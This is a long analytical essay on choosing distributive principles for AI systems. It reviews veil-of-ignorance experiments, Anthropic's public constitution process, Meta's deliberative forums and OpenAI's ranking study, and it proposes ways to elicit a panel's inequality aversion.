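Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 63 chose a floor constraint, ten chose to maximize the average, seven chose a range constraint and only one chose to maximize the floor. Five of these groups decided by majority vote, and the other 76 needed unanimity and reached it. Seven Polish groups that needed unanimity failed to agree, but the experimenters there had called for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse.

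The transcripts suggest that students favored a floor constraint because it accommodated three concerns. They wanted nobody to go hungry or homeless, they worried that a generous guarantee would discourage work, and many felt that people were entitled to what they earned. Several saw a range constraint as a needless cap on ambition.

### Why a floor constraint is not a power mean

In the example of policies A (90 and 10), B (60 and 30) and C (35 each), a floor of 20 rules out A, because the second person gets only 10. B has a higher average than C, so the rule selects B. Maximin selects C.

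No value of ε reproduces the rule either. With the floor still at 20, the rule ranks (90, 20) above (60, 30), because both meet the floor and the first has the higher average. A power mean gives that ranking only when ε is below 1. The rule also ranks (20, 20) above (1,000, 19), because 19 is below the floor. A power mean gives that ranking only when ε is above about 14.5.

A floor constraint gives absolute priority to people below the floor and none to people above it, whereas the weight in a power mean declines gradually as people become better off. If specialists tried to infer ε from the answers of a member who favored a floor, the value would therefore depend on the cases they chose. The member would look utilitarian if everyone in the cases were above the floor, but could look close to maximin if some options left people below it.

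The floor constraint has a practical advantage over ε because the policy it selects doesn't depend on where engineers put zero on the benefit scale. If they add 100 to every benefit and to the floor, the rule selects the same policy. A panel could also state the floor in ordinary terms, such as requiring an assistant to handle at least 20 out of 100 requests well for every group of users.

Someone still has to choose the floor. In the example, a floor of 10 or less selects A, one above 10 and up to 30 selects B, and one above 30 and up to 35 selects C. Above 35, no policy qualifies, so the panel would need to have said in advance what the developer should do.

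The students agreed much less about how high the floor should be than about the principle. Their floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. The average was between $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities and about $19,700 in Warsaw. The North American averages were close to the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as a hypothetical poverty line. A group's general attitude to income redistribution explained 44% of the variation in its floor, and attitude and location together explained 57%. The students' backgrounds did not predict which principle they chose.

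Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that impartial reasoning produced the principle of a guaranteed minimum and that bargaining among people with different values set its level. An AI panel might likewise agree easily on a minimum but divide over how high to set it, and that number would determine which policy the developer adopted.

### What discussion changed

The students ranked the four principles several times, including before and after the discussion. They did not know their future incomes at either point, so the veil cannot explain a change between those two rankings. The table shows the share of students who ranked each principle first and the share of groups that chose it.

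| Principle | Students at the start | Students before discussion | Students after the group's choice | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 57% | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| Maximize the average | 20% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Range constraint | 13% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Maximize the floor | 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |

Reading the booklet and making choices alone moved some students toward maximizing the average. The discussion more than reversed this shift. During the discussion and vote, 93 of 409 students (23%) changed their first choice, and the floor constraint gained 51 supporters overall. Students also became more confident in their rankings.

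Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared this with ten groups that held no discussion and had a floor constraint of $9,900 imposed on them. Of those 50 students, 25 ranked the floor constraint first beforehand and 25 did afterwards. Ten changed their first choice, nearly the same rate as in the groups that talked, but their changes canceled out. Discussion therefore seems to have moved students in one direction more than it increased the number who changed their minds.

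Some of that push may have come from the vote rather than the arguments. The groups that had no discussion also had no vote, and students in the other groups gave their later rankings after voting, when they had a reason to think well of what they had just agreed to. Every member ranked the chosen principle first in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups. The other 56 each had at least one member who had compromised.

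Discussion probably did little to change which principle won. If random groups of five had voted according to their rankings before the discussion, with the most popular principle winning and ties broken by lot, about 75% would have chosen the floor constraint, compared with the 78% that actually did. On these figures, discussion mainly turned a plurality into a decision that everyone would accept.

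Most students still favored a floor constraint on income after they learned how it affected them. In 21 groups, students earned money by correcting spelling mistakes in difficult sociological texts, and the experimenters taxed the higher earners to bring everyone up to the floor. After three rounds of work and redistribution, 66 of the 105 students ranked the floor constraint first, compared with 68 before. At the end, students who had helped choose their principle were more confident in their rankings than those who had not. The least productive workers increased their output if their group had chosen the principle, but not if the experimenters had imposed it.

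### Stakes, students and a short list of options

Rawls and Harsanyi wrote about people's whole lives, but these students stood to gain or lose at most a few tens of dollars. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the stakes feel higher by widening the gap between good and bad outcomes and giving students a $40 credit from which they could only lose money. They also ran a version that removed every mention of justice. None of these changes significantly affected the level of the floor, but each comparison had only three to seven groups per version, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

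All the participants were students, but they came from quite different societies, since Poland still had a communist government at the time. Under the basic design, 9 of the 12 Polish groups that agreed chose a floor constraint, as did all 14 North American groups. In *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) reported a later experiment in which participants elected distributive rules. They likewise found that people generally accepted stark inequality as long as a strong income floor was in place.

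The order of the options is unlikely to explain the result, because maximizing the floor came first in the booklet and was the least popular. The wording may have mattered more, because the booklet stated that maximizing the floor meant nobody's income could rise unless the poorest gained too. Maximin is indifferent to gains that leave the poorest person's income unchanged, so some students may have rejected a stricter principle than the one Rawls defended.

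The booklet contained no prioritarian option, which is a more serious limitation for the choice of ε. It offered the two extremes and two compromises, and a student who wanted to give the worse-off extra weight at every level would probably have found the floor constraint the closest match. Students could add principles to the list, but few people would invent a welfare function during a 25-minute conversation. The experiments therefore show that groups preferred a compromise to either extreme, but not that they would prefer a floor to a moderate ε.

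The experiment also tested Harsanyi's view only loosely, because he recommended maximizing average utility, while the booklet offered the principle of maximizing average income. If an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, someone who accepts Harsanyi's theory could well favor a floor on incomes.

People choosing behind a veil of ignorance are moved by both concern for others and caution for themselves, because they might turn out to be the poorest. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people's preferences behind a veil differ from those they have as a social planner, who decides for others without being affected. Members of an AI panel would know whether they used the system and roughly how well it served them, so they would be in neither position.

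### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied the veil to AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant was one of four players harvesting trees in fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and expected a bonus that grew with the harvest. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest: collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the dense fields, or collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start.

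One group chose before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards. Everyone chose individually. In most versions, the other three players were bots that participants believed were human, so there was nobody to deliberate with. The basic version took about 11 minutes.

Most people behind the veil told the assistant to help the disadvantaged. The share was almost three-quarters, according to a chart in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary by two of the researchers (Gabriel and McKee, 2023). The veil raised the odds of this choice by a factor of 9.3 in the first study, 2.6 in the second, 2.2 in the third and 4.5 in the fourth. A factor of 2.6 would raise a share of 50% to about 72%.

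In the fifth study, participants saw only bar charts labeled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. Gabriel and McKee nevertheless describe the pattern as consistent across all five versions. The fifth study was one of the smaller ones, so the effect may have been present but too weak to detect. The words "most disadvantaged" may also have prompted much of the moral thinking in the other studies. A panel that works from charts should probably also discuss in words what each policy does.

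Weidinger and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices. Those behind the veil referred to fairness more often than the control group in every study except the fourth. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk and 2.5% or less for their politics. The researchers conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness and is not just a test of caution.

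The evidence that fairness motivated these choices is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because people gave their reasons after choosing. Someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair, whatever led to it. In the fourth study, the veil made participants more likely to help the disadvantaged even though they knew the other players were bots. They could hardly have been protecting anyone else's interests, so self-protection or habit must have played some part.

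The researchers then moved each participant to a random field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The informative cases are people whose original choice had benefited them but would now disadvantage them. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept to that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice in the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept to their choice.

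This resembles what Frohlich and Oppenheimer found after their students had paid taxes, although a third of the veil group abandoned their principle even with no money at stake. The comparison with the control group is also less favorable to the veil than it looks. People in the control group who helped the disadvantaged while disadvantaged themselves had often just followed their own interest, so it is unsurprising that they switched when their interest changed.

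The popularity of helping the worst-off seems to conflict with *Choosing Justice*, where only one of 81 groups chose to maximize the floor. The options offered can explain much of the difference. Suppose a person wants a floor of 20 and must choose between A (90 and 10) and C (35 each). A falls below the floor, so the person chooses C, as a supporter of maximin would. If B were also available, the person would prefer it. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such hybrid principles for AI. They call their principle prioritarian but describe it as maximizing the minimum outcome, so it is closer to maximin than to a moderate value of ε.

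In an interview for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the work a proof of concept involving a relatively small number of people in Britain. They added that such experiments cannot determine principles for AI on their own, because that requires a democratically legitimate process.

### Voting between redistribution schemes

A panel could also judge schemes by living under them for a while. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four people play an investment game online. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same number, between two and ten. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a redistribution scheme then divided it among them.

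The researchers compared three familiar schemes with one designed by an AI system. They trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, then used reinforcement learning to find the scheme that won the most votes from these simulated players. New human players played ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under one rival, then voted on which to play again.

The middle columns of the table show one case, in which the richer player contributes five of ten coins and the other three each contribute both of their coins, so the fund grows from 11 to 17.6. The last column shows the AI scheme's share of the vote against each rival across all the starting conditions.

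| Rival scheme | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Vote for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players contributed | 2.5 | 5 | 54.5% |

The AI's scheme resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. When the starting positions were most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian scheme. It won 57.2% of the vote against a scheme that the researchers had optimized for perfectly rational players. That scheme paid mainly the three poorer players, and it failed because the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. The AI's scheme also won 62.4% of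 the vote against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote they received.

No value of ε describes the winning scheme, because the scheme depends on what people did as well as on what they ended up with. This fits the wider research that Schokkaert and Tarroux survey, in which people care a great deal about whether income differences come from effort or luck.

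The project is called "Democratic AI", but the players voted without discussing anything. Saetra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object that the project is essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. The votes are also weaker evidence about fairness than the name suggests. In pilot tests, Koster and colleagues found that the best predictor of a player's vote was how much a scheme had paid them relative to the coins they started with. The players knew their positions, and three of the four were never richer than the fourth, so the procedure comes closer to an ordinary election than to a choice behind a veil of ignorance. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure, as a general method, could favor majorities over minorities.

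Later work has improved the method without adding discussion. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review partly by the same researchers, describes a follow-up that began with a random scheme and alternated between collecting votes and retraining. After about seven cycles, it produced a scheme more popular than strong alternatives devised by people. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy and overlooks deliberation, and they suggest that language models may eventually help people reach agreement by talking.

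### From incomes to AI systems

Only some of the students' reasons for choosing a floor constraint would apply to an AI system. They rejected more generous rules largely because they expected taxes and guarantees to weaken the incentive to work. When a developer devotes training effort to badly served users, other users miss out on some improvement, but this gives nobody a reason to work less. A panel that understood this might accept more redistribution than the students did.

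The case for a minimum relied on hunger and homelessness. An assistant that helps people claim food benefits or understand a diagnosis may have a comparable threshold, below which it fails people in ways that matter. It is hard to say what the threshold would be for an assistant that mostly polishes emails. Panel members considering that assistant might see no point at which priority should stop, and a gradual rule such as a power mean would then describe their view better than a minimum would.

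A fixed floor also becomes less demanding as AI systems improve. Suppose a developer has 60 units of training effort, and each unit adds two points of benefit for the first group of users or one point for the second. A floor of 20 points sends 20 units to the second group and the rest to the first, for benefits of 80 and 20. A power mean with ε = 0.5 gives the same result. If the effort doubles to 120 units, the power mean gives the groups 160 and 40, while the floor gives them 200 and 20, so the worse-served group gains nothing from the improvement. Because AI capabilities are rising quickly, a panel that chose a floor would need to revisit it often or tie it to what better-served users receive.

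Choices about distribution can also change with the setting, even when the possible divisions stay the same. In *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, Telle and Tjøtta (2023) asked people to decide how much to redistribute between two others. Changing only the context of the option to leave things alone strongly affected their choices. In one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, the five members agreed to split their earnings equally because they were all spending the same time in the same room, but said they would never choose this for a whole society.

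Reasoning behind the veil can favor different principles in different settings. In Huang, Bernhard and colleagues' *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), it moved people toward giving a scarce ventilator to younger patients, the choice that saves the most years of life. In the tree-harvesting game, it moved players away from the largest total. The two results may be compatible, since a person who dies young has had less life than one who dies old and so counts as worse off over a lifetime. Either way, an organizer could not predict a panel's view on one AI system from its view on another without knowing what the members took "worse off" to mean.

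Members' choices also depend on what they believe about the current distribution. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe research in which people in eastern and western Germany wanted about the same final distribution of wages. Easterners seemed to want more redistribution because they believed that existing wages were more unequal. Members of a panel on an AI system who answered "do more for the worst-served users" might likewise be expressing a belief about how badly the system serves those users now, so they should see the actual figures first.

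An organizer could use a few test cases to find out whether members want a floor or a gradual priority. Members would first state the minimum level of service everyone should receive. If they said 20, the organizer would ask them to choose between (90, 20) and (60, 30). A member who cares only about the floor would choose the first, and one whose ε is above 1 would choose the second.

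## What AI developers have asked the public

No AI developer appears to have put test cases like these to a panel, or to have offered the public a choice between utilitarian, prioritarian and egalitarian rules. Since 2023, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have mostly asked how a chatbot should treat the person using it, such as how humanlike, cautious or personal its answers should be. A few of their questions were almost about distribution, and one formula organizers used to count votes was a distributive rule.

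| Exercise | Question | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | Wrote short statements and voted on them |
| Democratic Inputs to AI (OpenAI, 2023) | How could the public help set rules for AI? | Tried out procedures that ten funded teams had designed |
| Community Forum (Meta, 2023) | Which principles should guide how chatbots deal with users? | Rated proposals before and after discussing them |
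| Community Forum (Meta, 2024) | How should AI agents personalize their help and interact with users? | Rated proposals before and after discussing them |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | Which answers should a chatbot give? | Ranked four answers to each request |
| Industry-wide forum (Stanford and several companies, November 2025) | How should AI agents behave? | Took part in a deliberative poll |
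| Anthropic Public Record (late 2025) | What do Americans hope, fear and want from AI? | Answered a survey |

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic trained its models with a method called Constitutional AI. For each prompt, a grader model chose which of two responses better fitted a written principle, and Anthropic used those choices in training. The company's employees had compiled the principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reported an attempt by the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, to draw the principles from the public instead. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller account in a paper with the same title.

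About 1,000 American adults received the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes could add their own statements. They did not discuss anything with one another, and the organizers showed them no examples of what a chatbot would do under a given rule.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, technically infeasible, or about product capabilities rather than values. That left 275, and the average participant voted on fewer than one in seven of them.

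One of the removed statements would have denied people with a criminal record access to AI. Who should have access is a distributive question, but the format mostly excluded it because every statement had to be a rule for the chatbot's responses. The organizers would probably also have removed a demand that Anthropic put more training effort into helping badly served users, since that would be a rule for the company.

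They then selected statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing responses, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

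The finished text has 75 principles, and about half of its concepts overlap with those in Anthropic's list of 58. It emphasizes objectivity and accessibility more than Anthropic's list does, and it more often describes behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid.

### Statements about equality and priority

In early trials, people were confused about what to write, so the organizers started the website with 21 statements of their own. Several were about distribution or equality. The table compares these with participants' statements on the subject and with the final list in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

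| Statement, in shortened form | Who wrote it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the needs of marginalized communities | Organizers | Left out |
| Correct historical injustices and systemic biases | Organizers | Left out |
| Put the common good above individual preferences or rights | Organizers | Left out |
| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | Organizers | Left out |
| Respect rights to equality and fair treatment | Organizers | Included |
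| Act in line with universal human equality | Organizers | Included, merged with the next |
| Treat everyone equally well | Participants | Included, merged with the previous one |
| Be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities | Participants | Included |

The statement on marginalized communities comes closest to a prioritarian rule. Neither account covers how people voted on it, but its absence from the constitution implies a score below the cutoff. With two opinion groups, a statement that 85% of each group approved would score 0.7225 and just miss, as would one that 95% of one group and 75% of the other approved. The published constitution therefore doesn't show whether the statement was deeply unpopular or had a large majority behind it.

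Anthropic explains that the statements on the common good and individual liberty, which the two opinion groups disagreed about, were dropped. It lists them among conflicting "public statements", although both came from the organizers' list. People voted on each statement separately, so the process had no way to choose between them. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other had approved the first statement, and the reverse had been true of the second, both would have scored 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3). Dropping both left the model without guidance on a question that divided the public.

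Neither statement mentions the worst-off, so even a clear winner would not have settled the value of ε. Someone who puts the common good first could measure it with any ε, since a power mean scores the whole group whether ε is 0 or 5. Putting liberty first limits what anyone may do to raise that score.

The principles on equality that were included are ambiguous in a different way. This exercise produced the instruction about treating everyone equally well, which could favor either policy A or policy C in the two-person example. The instruction combines a statement from an organizer with one from a participant, and nobody had to specify whether "equally well" referred to how the chatbot treats people or to how much they gain.

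The principle on disability is more informative because the organizers had suggested no statements about disability. Participants submitted three, which were merged into an instruction to choose the response that is most accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. So the public favored special attention to one disadvantaged group, even though a general statement about marginalized communities failed.

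One possible reason is that "marginalized communities" sounds political in the United States, unlike "people with disabilities." Another is that prioritizing some people puts others second, while a chatbot can become more accessible without obviously taking anything from anyone. The second reason matters more for ε, which only makes a difference when helping one person means another loses something. The votes are consistent with both explanations, but an organizer could test them by asking about the same sacrifice twice, once for each group.

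Replacing Anthropic's principles with the public's would also have removed some distributive content. Anthropic's list included principles favoring responses that respect rights to an adequate standard of living, education and healthcare, and responses unlikely to offend people from less rich countries. The public list includes neither, perhaps because nobody proposed them in a form that voters approved.

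### A voting formula with ε = 1

Polis found two opinion groups among the participants, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) puts their sizes at 708 and 386. (The total exceeds the final 1,002 participants, apparently because it includes people whom the organizers later removed, so the calculations below are approximate.) With two groups, the group-aware consensus of a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

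Huang and colleagues chose this score to guard against a tyranny of the majority. They do not call it a welfare function, but it ranks statements in the same order as the power mean with ε = 1. That power mean is the geometric mean of the two approval rates, which equals the square root of the score.

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one approve a first statement, and 76% of each group approve a second. Which statement ranks higher depends on how the organizers count approvals.

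| Rule | First statement (95%, 60%) | Second statement (76%, 76%) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all participants | 83% | 76% | First |
| Average of the two groups (ε = 0) | 77.5% | 76% | First |
| Group-aware consensus (ε = 1) | 0.570 | 0.578 | Second |
| Approval in the less favorable group (maximin) | 60% | 76% | Second |

The second statement came out ahead because the organizers multiplied the two groups' rates instead of averaging them, and because they counted the groups equally although one was nearly twice as large. With the groups counted equally, a power mean of the two rates puts the second statement ahead at any ε above about 0.75. If the organizers had still multiplied the rates (ε = 1) but weighted the groups by size, the first statement would have won again, by about 0.81 to 0.76.

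Together these decisions determine how much each vote counts. When 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group approve, one more approval in the smaller group raises the score about 2.9 times as much as one more in the larger group. The smaller group's size accounts for a factor of about 1.8, and its lower approval rate accounts for a factor of about 1.6.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", in which the principles that most participants chose would govern. A statement did need a majority to get in, but the cutoff of 0.723 meant that it also needed at least 72.3% approval in each group, even if everyone in the other group approved it. A statement approved by everyone in the larger group and 72% of the smaller one would have failed with about 90% support overall, while one approved by 73% of the larger group and everyone in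 the smaller one would have passed with about 83%.

The formula probably made little difference for most statements, because people agreed about them. The median score was 0.70, the score a statement gets when about 84% of each group approves it. But the formula matters most where groups differ, and people tend to differ about distribution. The approval rates used in the formula were also rough estimates. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 140, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. An approval rate based on 50 votes can easily be off by ten percentage points, enough to move a statement across the cutoff.

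The organizers, not the participants, chose the formula and the cutoff. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of discretion and list many of their decisions, but they treat the formula as a measure of consensus, not a view about fairness.

Inequality aversion in the voting formula also differs from inequality aversion in the AI system. The formula gives extra weight to whichever opinion group likes a statement less, and that group need not be worse off in any other respect. If a statement would help people whom a chatbot serves badly, but comfortable users in a smaller or less favorable opinion group dislike it, their disapproval lowers the score more than it would in a simple count. A vote-counting rule with a positive ε can therefore block a principle that also has a positive ε. Something like this may have happened to the statement on marginalized communities, but confirming it would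 require the statement's vote shares.

### Two models that differed only in their constitutions

Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. It kept everything else the same, including the training data and the random seeds, so that any difference in behavior would come from the principles.

The models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and the other scored 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively. People who compared the models' answers found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report that the model trained on Anthropic's constitution was rated more harmless by 22 Elo points, a barely significant gap that corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

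The clearest difference was in social bias. On a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer ambiguous questions, the public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, including age, race, religion and socioeconomic status. The improvement was particularly large for disability. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to the public's emphasis on accessibility, but it would have had to train a third model without the accessibility principle to confirm it.

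This is decent evidence that changing a model's written principles can alter how it treats different groups. But a model can avoid a stereotype about disabled people without giving disabled users more useful help. None of the evaluations measured how well each model served different groups of users, which a test of distribution would have done. They also did not directly measure whether the models followed their constitutions.

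The training setup may also have reduced the effect of the public's principles. Anthropic used the same database of prompts for both models and later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles had little bearing on those prompts. For example, a principle on accessibility can't change much if hardly any of the prompts involve accessibility.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic gap in how they handled conflicts between principles. They included each principle independently and left the model to resolve the conflicts, and they write that such trade-offs need much more human input. They also didn't weight principles by importance. Merging reduced ten statements on objectivity to four principles and two on equality to one, so if training drew on every principle equally often, themes with more principles in effect got more weight. Nobody had voted on those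 weights, which are similar in kind to ε.

The researchers suggest several improvements, such as showing participants how a model would behave, letting them deliberate, and asking them to judge particular cases. Each would make the exercise more like the methods health economists use to estimate inequality aversion.

### Meta's forums

Meta's forum, held over a weekend in October 2023, was a deliberative poll. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, nearly twice as many as planned. They considered 38 proposals on how chatbots should engage with users, each with arguments for and against. A control group of 1,108 people answered the questionnaires before and after the forum but did not take part in it.

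Most proposals concerned a user's relationship with a chatbot, and participants most consistently wanted users to know what was happening and to have control over it. After deliberating, 25% to 38% of participants, depending on the country, favored letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Support was 78% to 88% when the proposal said that users would know and could delete their history. Majorities in every country opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing users, but supported it if users were informed.

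Letting each user decide is a sensible answer to such questions, but users cannot each set their own ε, so the forum's strongest result offers little guidance about distribution.

The item closest to a distributive question concerned where chatbots should get their perspectives. One proposal was that chatbots draw on organizations in the user's country regardless of those organizations' human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups. Another was that chatbots draw on these organizations unless their perspectives violated fundamental human rights or marginalized some groups. The table shows support for the proposals before and after deliberation.

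| Country | Regardless of how they treat marginalized groups | Unless they violate rights or marginalize groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 53.5% → 43.7% | 53.4% → 61.3% |
| Germany | 28.3% → 30.0% | 57.5% → 70.4% |
| Spain | 34.5% → 34.4% | 59.5% → 68.1% |
| United States | 35.3% → 38.7% | 51.4% → 62.4% |

After deliberation, the version with safeguards led by 18 to 40 percentage points. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about whether a source respected human rights and marginalized groups than about whether it was local, national or international. Deliberation seems to have strengthened this view, although only three of the eight changes were statistically significant: the fall in Brazil and the rises in Germany and the United States.

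The result is weak evidence about ε. The proposal limits which sources are acceptable but gives no group priority in receiving benefits. It also combines marginalization with human rights, so a participant might have supported it for the sake of free speech or fair trials. Finally, it specifies no tradeoff, so participants did not have to accept worse answers for most users in order to exclude a source that mistreated a few.

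Participants could also support both versions, even though they conflict. In Brazil, the two figures add up to 105% after deliberation, so at least 5% of participants must have backed both a policy of using sources regardless of how they treat marginalized groups and a policy of not doing so. Before deliberation, the minimum was 7%. The actual overlap may be much larger. A choice between policies A, B and C would not allow this, because a developer can adopt only one of them.

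Chang and colleagues also tested what participants learned. Participants improved most on the question of what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", with correct answers rising from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States. After the weekend, fewer than half of participants in every country could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work, and in Brazil the share fell from 38.2% to 36.5%.

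None of the five questions tested whether participants understood the consequences of the proposals they rated. Testing this would matter more for a panel on ε.

One change in opinion was relevant to fairness. The share of participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0% in the United States and from 52.6% to 63.9% in Spain. No proposal addressed what a developer should sacrifice to reduce those biases, so the forum's results do not show what trade-offs participants would accept.

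Deliberation could also shift opinion in different directions in different countries. Support for humanlike chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7% in Spain but fell from 41.9% to 39.6% in Germany. Each country deliberated separately in its own language, so the difference may reflect national attitudes or the course of the discussions. A developer that wanted one ε for a worldwide product would have the same difficulty interpreting results from national panels.

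Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, according to a second *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025). They considered how proactive and personal agents should be, and weighed trade-offs involving consent, transparency and humanlike behavior. These questions again concern one user and one system. In November 2025, Stanford and a group of companies including Meta held the industry-wide forum, also on agents.

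A question about agents could easily raise distributive issues. If an agent books the last cheap appointment at a clinic for its user, someone else has to wait or pay more. As more people send agents to compete for the same things, those who can afford the best agents may get a larger share. A forum could ask whether agents should ever hold back for people who are worse off, and by how much.

### OpenAI's grants and ranked answers

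OpenAI's 2023 grants funded procedures more than answers, and the program sought abstract principles, which left little opportunity to ask about something like the value of ε. Its 2025 collective alignment study used concrete cases instead. Participants ranked four possible answers to the same request. A language model that OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

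This format improves on voting on statements because each ranking implies a judgment about how values trade off. A person can agree with both honesty and kindness, but has to favor one when ranking a blunt answer against a gentle one. However, participants did not weigh the principles against one another directly, and the answers they compared differed in what a chatbot would say to one person rather than in how benefits would be spread across many.

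Agreement of 80% is also weak evidence of agreement on any particular principle. Suppose the order in 5 of every 100 comparisons depended on how much priority the worse-off should receive. A ranker that got all five of these wrong but followed the public's view everywhere else would still agree 95% of the time. To measure agreement about distribution, OpenAI would have to choose cases where different values of ε favor different answers, and report agreement on those cases separately.

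### What the nearest questions reveal

Anthropic consulted the general public again in November and December 2025, surveying 51,993 Americans. Asked to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% chose curing diseases and 36% chose helping people with disabilities, the two most popular answers (Anthropic, 2026). Together with the disability principle from 2023, this suggests that many Americans want AI to help people with a clear and specific need. That fits a prioritarian view, but it fits a utilitarian one equally well, since curing a serious disease does a great deal of good per person.

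Respondents to the survey also said whom they trust to decide how AI is developed and used: 15% trusted AI companies, 20% the federal government and 43% independent experts. These results support the case against leaving ε to developers, but they don't show that people would prefer a citizens' panel to experts. Anthropic has separately said that it wants to learn from philosophers, clergy, lawyers and civic leaders about questions such as the content of Claude's constitution. These groups may well have useful views on distribution, but they are not a sample of the public.

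People can endorse help for disabled users, sources that respect every group, and equal treatment for everyone without giving anything up. A developer has to know what people would still endorse if it made the chatbot noticeably worse for other users. High agreement in these exercises is therefore weak evidence about ε, and the widest disagreements, such as the one over liberty and the common good, may be a better guide to what a panel would argue about.

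OpenAI could ask the question properly with only a small change to its ranking format, by having participants rank policies for the whole system instead of answers to one request. A single ranking of the policies from the two-person example, A (90 and 10), B (60 and 30) and C (35 each), would place a person's ε within a range.

| Ranking, best first | Implied ε |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Below about 0.3 |
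| B, A, C | Between about 0.3 and 0.74 |
| B, C, A | Between about 0.74 and 5.1 |
| C, B, A | Above about 5.1, including maximin |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | No value fits |

A fourth policy, D (75 and 20), would help identify people who want a guaranteed minimum. Someone who insists on a floor of 20 and otherwise maximizes the average would rank D first, then B, then C, and A last because it falls below the floor. No value of ε gives that order, because D ranks above B only when ε is below about 0.4, and C ranks above A only when ε is above about 0.74. An organizer who saw this ranking could ask the person whether they want a floor instead of discarding the answer as a mistake.

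## Whom the panels represented

The outcome of a vote between policies A, B and C depends on who votes. A panel can represent a population by having a similar mix of ages, incomes and regions. It can also include the people a system affects, some of whom live abroad or never use the system. Or it can let the people the system serves worst explain their situation and influence the outcome. A panel can do any one of these without the others.

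Suppose an assistant serves 95% of a country's adults well and 5% badly, perhaps because the 5% read poorly or speak a minority language. A perfectly representative panel of 40 would include two badly served people. That would be a fair share on most questions, but a panel on ε decides how much the well served should give up for the badly served, and 38 of its 40 members would be well served.

Two badly served members can do little to change the result. If the panel takes the median and both want a higher ε than every other member, the median moves only from the 50th percentile of the other members' answers to about the 53rd. If organizers gave badly served people 30% of the seats, it would move to about the 71st.

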